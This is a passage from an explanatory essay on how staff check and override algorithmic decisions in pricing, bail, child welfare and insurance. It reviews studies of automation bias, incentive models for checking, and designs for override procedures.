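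Merchants' overrides reduced profits on products with stable or declining sales but raised them on products with growing sales. A likely reason is that the tool has years of data on old products and little on new ones, while a merchant may hear from customers about a new part before it shows up in the sales data.

The online fashion shop Zalando ran two larger experiments. Its algorithm sets a weekly discount for each product in each country to maximise profit given a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one. They know about trends that are hard to turn into data, but their discounts are cruder than the algorithm's because each one applies to all countries. During the study, their changes covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

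*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes both experiments. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, and included only those managers' changes to the algorithm's prices that the company's software predicted would do badly. The software compared the profit margin it predicted at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. Blocking these changes raised profits, most where the software had predicted the worst results.

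That experiment could not show whether managers were useful overall, since it left out their most promising ideas. The second experiment included every kind of change and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking all changes reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. But the changes that the software predicted would do well raised profits. Blocking the ones it predicted would do badly again seemed to raise profits, though this time the effect was not statistically significant.

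The software could predict which managers were right to override it. It had no data on what a manager knew about fashion, but it could estimate how much her price would cost if she was wrong. A deep discount on a product that was already selling well needs very strong private information to justify it, just as a call with a score of 1% needs a much higher likelihood ratio than one with a score of 10%.

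Other research is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite research on heart patients in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from medical guidelines. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less than other people do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not fit.

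### Why some overrides help

Overrides can only help if staff know something the system does not, and that is least likely where the system has plenty of relevant data. This fits the car-parts merchants, who did well with growing products, and the hotline staff, who did well when the software had lost part of the file. It does not explain the difference between good and bad judges, who sat in the same court, heard similar cases and so probably had access to much the same information. Only some of them could tell which parts mattered.

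People usually learn to make that distinction from feedback, and bail judges get very little. A judge never finds out how a defendant she detained would have behaved. If one she released is arrested again, the new case generally goes to a different judge. This may be why long experience was not clearly linked to good overrides in court. The same explanation would also fit the finding that senior screeners, who seldom learn what became of a child, were no better than temporary staff at compensating for wrong scores.

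Managers at Zalando see their sales within days, but even that can mislead them. Suppose a manager has 100 jackets with a list price of €100 and overrides the algorithm's 30% discount with a 50% one. She sells them all for €5,000, which looks like a success. At the algorithm's discount, the shop might have sold only 90, but for €6,300. Without an experiment, she can't tell that her override may have reduced revenue by €1,300.

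Staff may also override the system for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. If a judge releases a man who then kills someone, the newspapers may report it, but nobody reports on the harmless man she kept in jail. The risk of such publicity could contribute to the sudden caution after a violent arrest, although Angelova and colleagues think it more likely that recent, vivid events distort judges' sense of risk. Managers in a shop may care more about clearing stock in their own department than about the company's profit.

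Incentives may also affect which errors staff correct. The hotline's screeners mostly caught scores that were too low, and they have most reason to fear missing a child in danger. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study from Maryland, where clerical errors had led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but followed mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Both patterns could be rational. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, for example, screeners should look harder for scores that are too low.

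### Whether the system's target is a fair test

These comparisons often measure success by the outcome the system was built to predict. That is fair to the bail judges, because the law gives them the same aim as the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the low-skilled judges were pursuing another aim. These judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since on average they did worse than the algorithm on both. They also did badly within groups of similar defendants, and when the researchers counted only new arrests or only missed court dates. The researchers warn that their method would not suit sentencing, where a judge may properly weigh several aims.

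The same test is much less fair to hotline staff. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened. By this standard, the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, and staff using the tool were right 46.5% of the time. Both figures are low, partly because an investigation counts as a mistake whenever neither event follows, even if it helped the family.

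Staff told the researchers that they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now, not to predict either event. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether a parent was using drugs. They thought a second report was a poor sign of danger because separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite. They also pointed out that children may enter foster care after a family conflict without any abuse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such comparisons may judge staff on a task they are not trying to do.

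The outcomes also depend partly on the decision being evaluated. Only the agency can start the process of removing a child, so investigating a report makes removal more likely, and a removal makes the decision to investigate look correct. Dismissing a report makes removal less likely but leaves more opportunity for a second report. When staff disagreed with the tool, the recorded outcome is the one that followed their decision, and nobody knows what would have followed the tool's. The comparison could therefore be biased in favor of either the staff or the tool.

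The standard can count a sensible override as a mistake, as with the boy in custody. If a court placed him in foster care after his release, the county's data would make it look as if a caseworker had wrongly dismissed a child with the maximum score. But visiting his home while he was locked up would have achieved nothing, and the target doesn't measure whether a visit would help.

But staff cannot justify every bad result by saying they had other aims. If screeners override the tool to protect children from immediate harm, the children they pick out should suffer more injuries, or live in worse conditions, than others with the same score. Researchers could check this. Research cited by Cheng and colleagues has already tested the tool in this way, and linked higher scores to more hospital stays for injuries. Until the screeners' overrides are tested too, nobody can say whether staff are better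 than the tool at what they are trying to do.

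## Why staff defer to the system, or override it wrongly

Bail judges often overrode an algorithm and did worse than it, while staff at Poland's job centres hardly ever overrode theirs. Workers who check a system have limited attention, and they may gain nothing by finding a mistake or get into trouble for disagreeing. These pressures can make them follow the system too often or override it for bad reasons, so neither case shows that anyone was careless.

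### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a worker misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a worker follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a study of students doing a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

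This finding has held up among professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. The doctors' average diagnostic score was 85% with error-free suggestions from a language model and 73% when some suggestions contained errors.

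It is less clear that people trust software more than they trust a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which a prediction about a teacher conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it among 904 members of the public, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm, but not among 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more alert to discrimination. The difference could also mean that the effect is unreliable. Selective adherence could explain why the Kentucky judges overrode lenient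 recommendations more often for Black defendants, but they may have had other reasons.

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who coined the term, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. The results are compatible because participants in the 2015 study had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Attitudes to algorithms vary, and people can lose more trust in software than they would in a person after seeing it make a mistake.

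### What caseworkers said about their scores

Laboratory tasks leave out colleagues and real families. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county had recently introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 and chose at random which teams could see it. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each of the 207 reports in the transcripts. Teams with access were supposed to discuss the report first, then look at the score and take it into account.

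When the score matched their own view, caseworkers said something like "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers found no instance of a team questioning such a score.

Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. After a difficult discussion, one team saw an 8 and learned nothing from it, and a caseworker elsewhere called a 12 "a very neutral number". But an 8 was informative, because children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal from home within two years, compared with 35% for those who scored 20. The screen showed these percentages, but caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

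Very high and very low scores got more attention, but when a score contradicted a team's view, the caseworkers usually looked for faults in the score. They argued that it lacked context and gave too much weight to old records or to particular risks, such as a parent's drinking. Some objections were sound, because the model had no data on the current report and could not account for a new injury. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight. Several caseworkers also wrongly assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, when the model did not use them.

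Missing context is a reason to doubt every score, including those that match the team's own view. Caseworkers who raise it only when they dislike the score will nearly always keep the view they started with.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team was about to dismiss a report of physical abuse but took another look at some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had decided to dismiss a report because the child already had an open case, but after seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that case.

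Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they took as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. It may also show something more worrying. Two good judges of the same danger should often agree, even if neither listens to the other. Either the caseworkers and the model were judging different things, or at least one of them was judging badly. (The estimate is imprecise, so a modest association is still possible.)

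The study covers one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Scores had more influence in a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that when supervisors could see the score, the highest-risk children received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Part of the fall may have come from the placements themselves, because a child who has left home is less likely to be named in another report about that home. Even so, the trial suggests that paying attention to extreme scores can help.

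### Why checking pays less as the system improves

Even a worker with no psychological bias may check less as the system improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who receives an AI system's answer and can check it or pass it on. The system is wrong with probability *p*. If the worker puts in effort *e*, which has disutility *c*(*e*) for her, she catches a wrong answer with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is therefore right with probability 1 − *p* + *p* × *q*(*e*).

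Suppose her employer pays a bonus *w* for each right answer. She will increase her effort until the expected gain from a little more of it equals the cost:

*w* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching an error, and *c*′(*e*) is how much it adds to her cost. If *p* falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus has to rise tenfold to produce the same effort.

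In an invented example, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2 in pounds, so full effort costs the worker the equivalent of 50p a case. The employer wants her to catch 80% of errors and loses £1,000 for each one that gets through.

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed per right answer | £8 | £80 |
| Average bonus paid per case | £7.84 | £79.84 |
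| Errors caught per 1,000 cases | 80 | 8 |
| Loss avoided per case | £80 | £8 |

With the worse system, the employer pays about £8 a case in bonuses to avoid £80 of losses. With the better one, it would pay about £80 to avoid £8, so it will stop paying for checks. The bonus is so expensive because the worker earns it mostly for answers that the system got right without her. The checks would still be worth making, because they cost her only 32p of effort.

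Bastani and Cachon called this the human–AI contracting paradox. Building on their work, Yin and colleagues prove that if the worker is indifferent to risk and her pay rises in proportion to her right answers, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Under other payment rules based only on accuracy, including those that use random spot checks or compare her answers with colleagues', the minimum payment may grow more slowly, but it still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

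These results assume that pay can't fall below zero. In the example, a fine of £80 for each missed error would produce the same effort as the bonus and cost the worker only 16p a case on average. But few people would accept an £80 fine in a job that pays pennies a case. Managers who threaten to dismiss staff for a missed error use a similar incentive.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of cases, *ρ*, where it already knows the right answer, and pay the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. Her effort then depends on *ρ* and the bonus instead of on *p*. If the employer in the example planted errors in 5% of cases and paid £16 for each correction, the worker would catch 80% of errors for an average bonus of 64p a case, however rarely the system went wrong by itself. The worker must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so the employer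 might reuse the system's past mistakes.

In experiments, a sampling method built on this scheme cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% with survey data and about 70% with protein data. But the researchers assumed how workers would respond to the payments, so the experiments do not show that people behave this way. The scheme also suits data labelling better than a child-protection hotline, where a false score on a live call could put a child at risk.

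Many nurses and caseworkers check the system's decisions because they care about the people involved, but they find fewer errors as the system improves. If checking a case takes two minutes and catches every error, a nurse finds one error for about every 20 minutes of checking when the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and one for every 200 minutes when it is wrong in 1%. After a morning of checking without finding an error, she may reasonably decide to spend the time on her patients.

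### Overriding to look skilled

Workers may also override too often because they want to look skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who forecasts which of two outcomes will happen. She knows whether she is skilled, but her manager does not. Her own judgment is more accurate than the algorithm if she is skilled and less accurate if she is not. The manager sees both forecasts and eventually the outcome, and the worker wants the manager to think she is skilled.

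Decisions would be most accurate if skilled workers used their own judgment and unskilled workers followed the algorithm. But then any override would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overriding too in order to look skilled. In Weitzner's equilibrium, unskilled workers override the algorithm at least some of the time when they disagree with it, even though they know it is more likely to be right.

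Suppose skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 70% and unskilled workers 60%. Solving the model with these invented figures gives the following results.

| | Skilled worker | Unskilled worker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that override the algorithm | 34% | 36% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 79% | 39% |
| Share of all forecasts that are right | 90% | 62% |

The unskilled worker would have been right 70% of the time if she had always followed the algorithm. The manager cannot tell that she is unskilled from how often she overrides it, because the skilled worker overrides it almost as often. Good and bad bail judges also had similar override rates.

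Weitzner shows that a less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse. Overriding such an algorithm does less harm, and skilled workers do it more often, so an override looks like a better sign of skill. Without an algorithm, Weitzner's model has an equilibrium in which all workers report their own judgment honestly, because the manager can assess them only by their accuracy.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. He also points to the bail judges but accepts that some of them may simply have made mistakes. In the model, the manager learns the outcome of every case, which is rarely possible on a child-protection hotline.

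### When agreement is easier

In Weitzner's model, overriding the system places no burden on the worker. In some hospitals, however, nurses have to explain a decision only when it departs from the software's recommendation. Because explaining takes time, a nurse there has the most reason to agree with the software on her busiest days, when she also has the least time to check it.

Managers may also blame staff more for a wrong override than for following wrong advice. Suppose the two mistakes do equal harm, but a manager blames a worker four times as much for the override. To minimise blame, the worker should override only if she is at least 80% sure that the system is wrong, whereas the organisation would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure. After deciding to dismiss a report, a Douglas County team similarly feared that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because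 of the score".

Software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), in *AI Governance in the Public Sector*, report that clerks questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of its decisions (Putri and Syahrina's review gives a looser figure, under 4%). Kuziemski and Misuraca attribute this to clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reactions and belief that the process was objective, but the rate alone cannot show how much each mattered.

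### A target for agreement

Some managers go further and set a target for agreement with the system. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing her with six million others in a database. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT obtained internal documents about the company's targets for case managers, and their 2023 articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Case managers were supposed to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023.

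The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so their combined stay could exceed the combined prediction by at most 1%. A case manager with 27 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, would have fewer than five extra days for all of them together. If one patient needed 16 more days of intravenous medicine, as in a case that an association of care providers described to the Senate, the case manager would exceed the limit unless other patients left early.

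She could miss the target even if the predictions were right on average. If individual stays varied around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days, the total for her 27 patients would exceed the limit nearly half the time by chance alone.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline, including dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth denied giving staff incentives to use the tool to refuse care. It said medical directors made these decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of how strictly managers enforced it is weaker because it comes mainly from three former employees, two of them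 anonymous.

The medical directors were supposed to judge cases independently, but they depended on case managers to assemble the records and recommend more care or a denial. When staff complained in 2021 that one reviewer kept rejecting their recommendations for longer care, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told the reporters that the company was not aware of such complaints and that it trained reviewers to read every document.

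A target like this can also make the predictions look accurate. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave that day, whether or not they have recovered, and predicted and actual stays will closely match. If the company adds those stays to its database, it will use them in later predictions as evidence of how long patients need.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that a judge let two contract claims go ahead and ruled that federal law barred most of the others. The remaining dispute is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

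The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines care coordinators who make recommendations. These records could show how managers used the target. The order leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage. In late September 2026, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply for class-action status and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027.

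According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint in the lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appeals against the denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Posts about the lawsuit often give the 90% as the algorithm's error rate. On the complaint's figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials in general, but very ill patients may be the least able to appeal.

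### What an override rate can show

An override rate measures how often staff and the system disagree, not who is right. In the following invented example, three offices use the same system, each on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The system is wrong in 50 cases at each office.

| Office | Overrides | Errors corrected | New errors made | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
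| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Offices A and B both override 5% of decisions, but B ends up with more than four times as many errors. Office C never overrides the system and has fewer errors than B. A manager who assumed that more overrides meant better oversight would rank B above C, and one who wanted more agreement with the system would rank C above A.

A count of overrides can miss disagreement. A caseworker who expects trouble over an override may change an answer on the form until the software gives the result she wants, and the record will show that she agreed with it. Agreement after a careful check also looks the same in the record as agreement without one. To find out whether staff are overseeing the system well, an organisation needs to know what they checked and whether they were right when they disagreed with it.

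## How to design an override that staff can use

To make an override useful, an organisation has to settle which cases staff may decide for themselves and what happens when a staff member thinks the system is wrong. Giving staff permission to override does little by itself. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), both the public and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make results worse. Even people who don't just follow an algorithm give more attention to the factors it highlights.

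### Dividing cases between system and worker

With full discretion, the worker sees a recommendation in every case and may always depart from it. This is the simplest design, and it lets workers act on facts that nobody foresaw, such as a relative's visit. But people with an algorithm's help often do worse than the algorithm would alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm.

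Removing all discretion may also lead staff to reject the system, because they cannot influence it. *Forecasting* (2020) reports that people object less to an algorithm if they can adjust its forecast, even slightly.

A second design allows overrides only in the types of case where staff are likely to do better than the algorithm. The car-parts merchants raised profits only on growing products, which had little historical data. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites another field experiment, in which an algorithm kept goods in stock more reliably than human buyers did, with less inventory. A child-protection agency might allow overrides for families who have just moved from another county, because their files are thin. But an important fact can turn up in any type of case, such as when a frightened neighbour rings about a family with a thick file, and this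 design would then prevent staff from acting on it.

An organisation can also limit the number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who makes a series of decisions and can override only a few of them. Each time, two households need one place in supported housing. The default gives it to the needier household, but the other one might benefit more. If so, an override brings a gain of Δ. The caseworker should override if

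Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1),

where *V*(*τ*, *k*) is the total benefit she can expect with *τ* decisions and *k* overrides left. The right-hand side is what she loses later by having one override fewer.

Suppose a worker has two decisions left and one override. Half the time an override would gain nothing, and otherwise it would gain 10 on average, so keeping it for the last decision is worth 5 on average. If every gain is exactly 10, she should override at the first opportunity. But if the gain is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 91 in the tenth, which also averages 10, she should pass up a gain of 1 and wait. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by the same amount does not change when she should override, because only the shape of the distribution matters. In a simulation with five overrides for 20 decisions, a worker who faced rare, very large gains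 kept most of her overrides until near the end.

The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers had no scoring tool, so the researchers reconstructed the usual pattern of placements and counted departures from it. The odds of a departure were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. For households that would usually have gone to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to choose an emergency shelter when more transitional places had recently opened. Both findings fit the idea that staff ration their discretion, but Monday's cases may differ from other days', and the study does not test whether limiting overrides improves decisions. A strict limit could also prevent a worker from acting on her best evidence if it arrives the day after she has used her last override.

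Even a strict limit on overrides does not leave the organisation fully in control. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, trained a model on 506 housing records, with set weights for two fairness goals. They found that many other weights would have led to the same decisions in at least 99% of cases. An overseer who may change one decision in a hundred can therefore replace the organisation's balance of goals with her own. This was a simulation without real staff, so it shows what a few overrides could do but not how caseworkers use them.

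### Recommendations that allow for what staff know

Another approach leaves the final decision with the worker but changes when she gets a recommendation and what it is. McLaughlin and Spiess formalize this. The system uses recorded data, *X*, while the worker has private information, *U*, which may overlap with *X*. The system applies a rule to *X* and sends a recommendation, *R*, which is 1 (act), 0 (don't act) or ∅ (no recommendation). The worker then makes a decision, *D*, and an outcome, *Y*, follows. The designer wants the best average outcome but controls only *R*.

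Let *A* be the decision the worker makes when she gets no recommendation. Let *C* be 1 in cases where she would follow a recommendation and 0 where she would ignore it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes her in the opposite direction. Then

*D* = *R* if there is a recommendation and *C* = 1, and *D* = *A* otherwise.

A recommendation therefore makes a difference only if the worker would follow it and would otherwise have done something else. If *τ* is the benefit of acting rather than not acting, the average outcome is

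E[*Y*(*A*)] + E[*τ* × (1 − *A*) × *C* × 1(*R* = 1)] − E[*τ* × *A* × *C* × 1(*R* = 0)].

E means the average over all cases, and 1(*R* = 1) is 1 when the system recommends action and 0 otherwise. The formula starts with the outcome of the worker's own decisions. It adds the benefit of acting in cases where a recommendation persuades her to act, and subtracts the benefit lost in cases where a recommendation persuades her not to.

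In this model, the usual design goal of being right as often as possible over all cases is best only under special conditions, such as when the worker has no private information and always follows the advice. Otherwise, the designer should concentrate on the cases where advice would change the worker's mind, and send no recommendation where it would usually change a good decision into a bad one.

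McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment with 1,083 people. Each person decided whether to hire 25 hypothetical applicants, who were either good or bad. Participants saw only each applicant's role, while the algorithm used only a personality type from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of the role alone, or of the type alone, could be right 76% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four algorithms or none.

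| Algorithm | Recommendation by personality type | Participants' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject A, hire B to E | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject A, hire D and E, none for B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Reject A and E, hire B to D | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage | Reject A and E, hire D, none for B and C | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm was the most accurate one possible without knowing the role. It recommended type E because three of the five applicants of that type were good. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without help. Of the other three type E applicants, only one was good, so the complementary algorithm recommended rejecting the type. Anyone who followed it blindly would have been right about 18 of the 25 applicants, one fewer than with the predictive algorithm. The complementary algorithm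 still led to the best decisions because participants often ignored it when the applicant was an engineer.

Withholding some recommendations improved on the predictive algorithm but not on the complementary one, although the difference between the last two rows of the table is not statistically significant. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 got at least one question about how it worked wrong. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly.

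The experiment was unusually favourable to this approach because its designers knew exactly what participants could see and how it related to the right answer. An agency does not know this about its screeners, but McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that it could learn from decisions staff made without the system. For a given type of case, the system would recommend action if the cases staff had left alone would, on average, have benefited from action. It would recommend against action if the cases in which staff had acted would have done better without it. Otherwise, it would make no recommendation.

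This rule is cautious, and it would not have found the best algorithm in the hiring experiment. Its basic version, applied to the participants who had no algorithm, would recommend hiring types B to E and give no advice about type A. The rule also requires knowing what would have happened under decisions nobody made, which is the selective labels problem. The researchers propose instead trying several sets of recommendations at random and keeping the one that works best for each type of case. This works if staff respond to a recommendation the same way whichever set it belongs to.

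Contrary advice also takes time to consider. Suppose a system is right in 60% of the cases where it contradicts a worker, and she gives way half the time, regardless of who is right. The advice then raises her accuracy in those cases from 40% to 50%. If a right decision is worth £30 more than a wrong one, the advice is worth £3 a case. If considering it takes £4 worth of her time, it would be better not to give it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, built an algorithm that gives advice selectively by weighing such costs against the chance that the worker will accept. It beat comparable methods on five datasets, but the researchers simulated the workers' behaviour.

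### Asking for the missing fact

An organisation can ask a worker for the information the system lacks instead of letting her replace its answer. Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, and the manager knows about an outdoor festival that will add 30. If her employer asks for her own forecast, she has to estimate total sales herself, and she may say 115 because she misremembers last week's sales. If her employer asks only how much to add for the festival, she says 30, and the forecast becomes 130. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves in a simplified model that the narrower question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error.

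*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews two laboratory experiments that suggest why this may help. In one, people received temperature data that was either highly or mildly useful for a forecast. They could tell the difference, but they did not weigh the data well or give it more weight over time. In the other, business students used correct rumours successfully and quickly spotted false ones. People may therefore be better at recognising a relevant fact than at judging how much difference it should make.

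After every hotline call, the system could ask staff whether the caller sounded frightened. Once the agency had enough cases, it could calculate how much a "yes" should change the estimated risk. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this simple format. It considers a decision-maker who needs information from someone whose motives she cannot rely on. Under the paper's assumptions, a yes-or-no report gives the best guaranteed result, however much the other person knows. But fixed questions cannot cover every relevant fact, such as whether the child is already in custody, so staff would still need an override.

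The answers can also show whether staff know anything useful. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use human judgment to separate cases that an algorithm can't distinguish. Suppose 500 calls have identical records and screeners mark 100 of them as worrying. If 8% of the marked calls and 2% of the others end in harm, the screeners have noticed something missing from the records. If the figure is about 3% in both groups, they probably haven't.

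| Design | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | Staff also override good recommendations | Laboratory studies and field studies, such as the one on bail |
| Overrides in chosen types of case | Important facts turn up in other cases too | Field experiments in retail |
| A limited number of overrides | The best reason may come after the last override | Theory and simulation |
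| Selective or complementary advice | Designers need to know what staff know | One online experiment and simulations |
| Asking for the missing fact | The agency needs outcomes to weigh the answers | Theory and laboratory experiments |

An organisation can combine these designs. For a child-protection hotline, the safest combination is probably to ask a few fixed questions on every call and let staff override any decision if they state a reason. A limit on overrides makes less sense here, because one missed child can matter more than many unnecessary visits.

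### The override procedure

A worker whose evidence contradicts the system also needs a practical way to use it. The steps below are based mostly on judgment, informed by failures such as Robodebt and Horizon, and less on trials of the steps.

Somebody on duty must have the authority to stop the system's decision. Colleen Taylor could tell a supervisor and a help desk that Robodebt was creating false debts, but neither could stop the debts. Stopping a decision usually does less damage than changing it, so an organisation can let every frontline worker stop a decision and reserve some changes for senior staff.

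The worker then needs time to check the case and access to the information behind the score. The screen should show what the score predicts, which records it uses and how old they are. Allegheny County's screeners could compensate for faulty scores because they could open the original files. Managers should treat the check as part of the job and exclude the time it takes from any target for handling time. Otherwise, each check worsens the worker's performance figure, and she has even less reason to check when the system rarely makes errors.

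Next, the staff member records her evidence against the recommendation in a sentence or two, such as "Caller whispered and hung up when a door opened." The note should state what she knows and how she knows it. It has to be short, because a long form gives her a reason to agree with the system. An office could also ask for a note in a random sample of cases where staff accept the recommendation, so that agreeing is not always quicker.

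While someone reviews the case, the organisation needs a safe default, meaning the option that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong. If a benefit debt is disputed, the safe default is to stop collecting, since the government can still recover the money later. If an insurer wants to end a patient's nursing care, it is to continue the care. On a hotline, waiting is dangerous, so the default may be a quick visit or another phone call. A default can be expensive if reviews take too long, which is a reason to set a deadline for the reviewer rather than put the burden on the client.

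High-stakes cases may need a second reader, who should form her own view before seeing the first reader's. Suppose each reader misjudges one case in five, independently of the other, and the system's decision stands unless both want to override it. When the system is right, they will wrongly override it in 4% of cases, compared with 20% for one reader. But when the system is wrong, they will correct it in only 64% of cases, compared with 80% for one reader. A second reader therefore makes most sense where a wrong override would do more harm than a missed correction, such as when staff want to dismiss a call that the system has marked as high-risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff in Allegheny County, who needed a supervisor's approval to do this, still caught some wrong scores.

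Staff also need protection from reprisal. A manager should judge an override by what the worker knew at the time, because most justified overrides on a hotline lead to visits that find no danger. Someone outside the worker's chain of command should hear complaints about punishment, and staff should be able to report suspected faults in the system directly to that person. The protection should cover honest mistakes, such as mishearing a caller, but need not cover dishonesty, such as inventing a frightened one.

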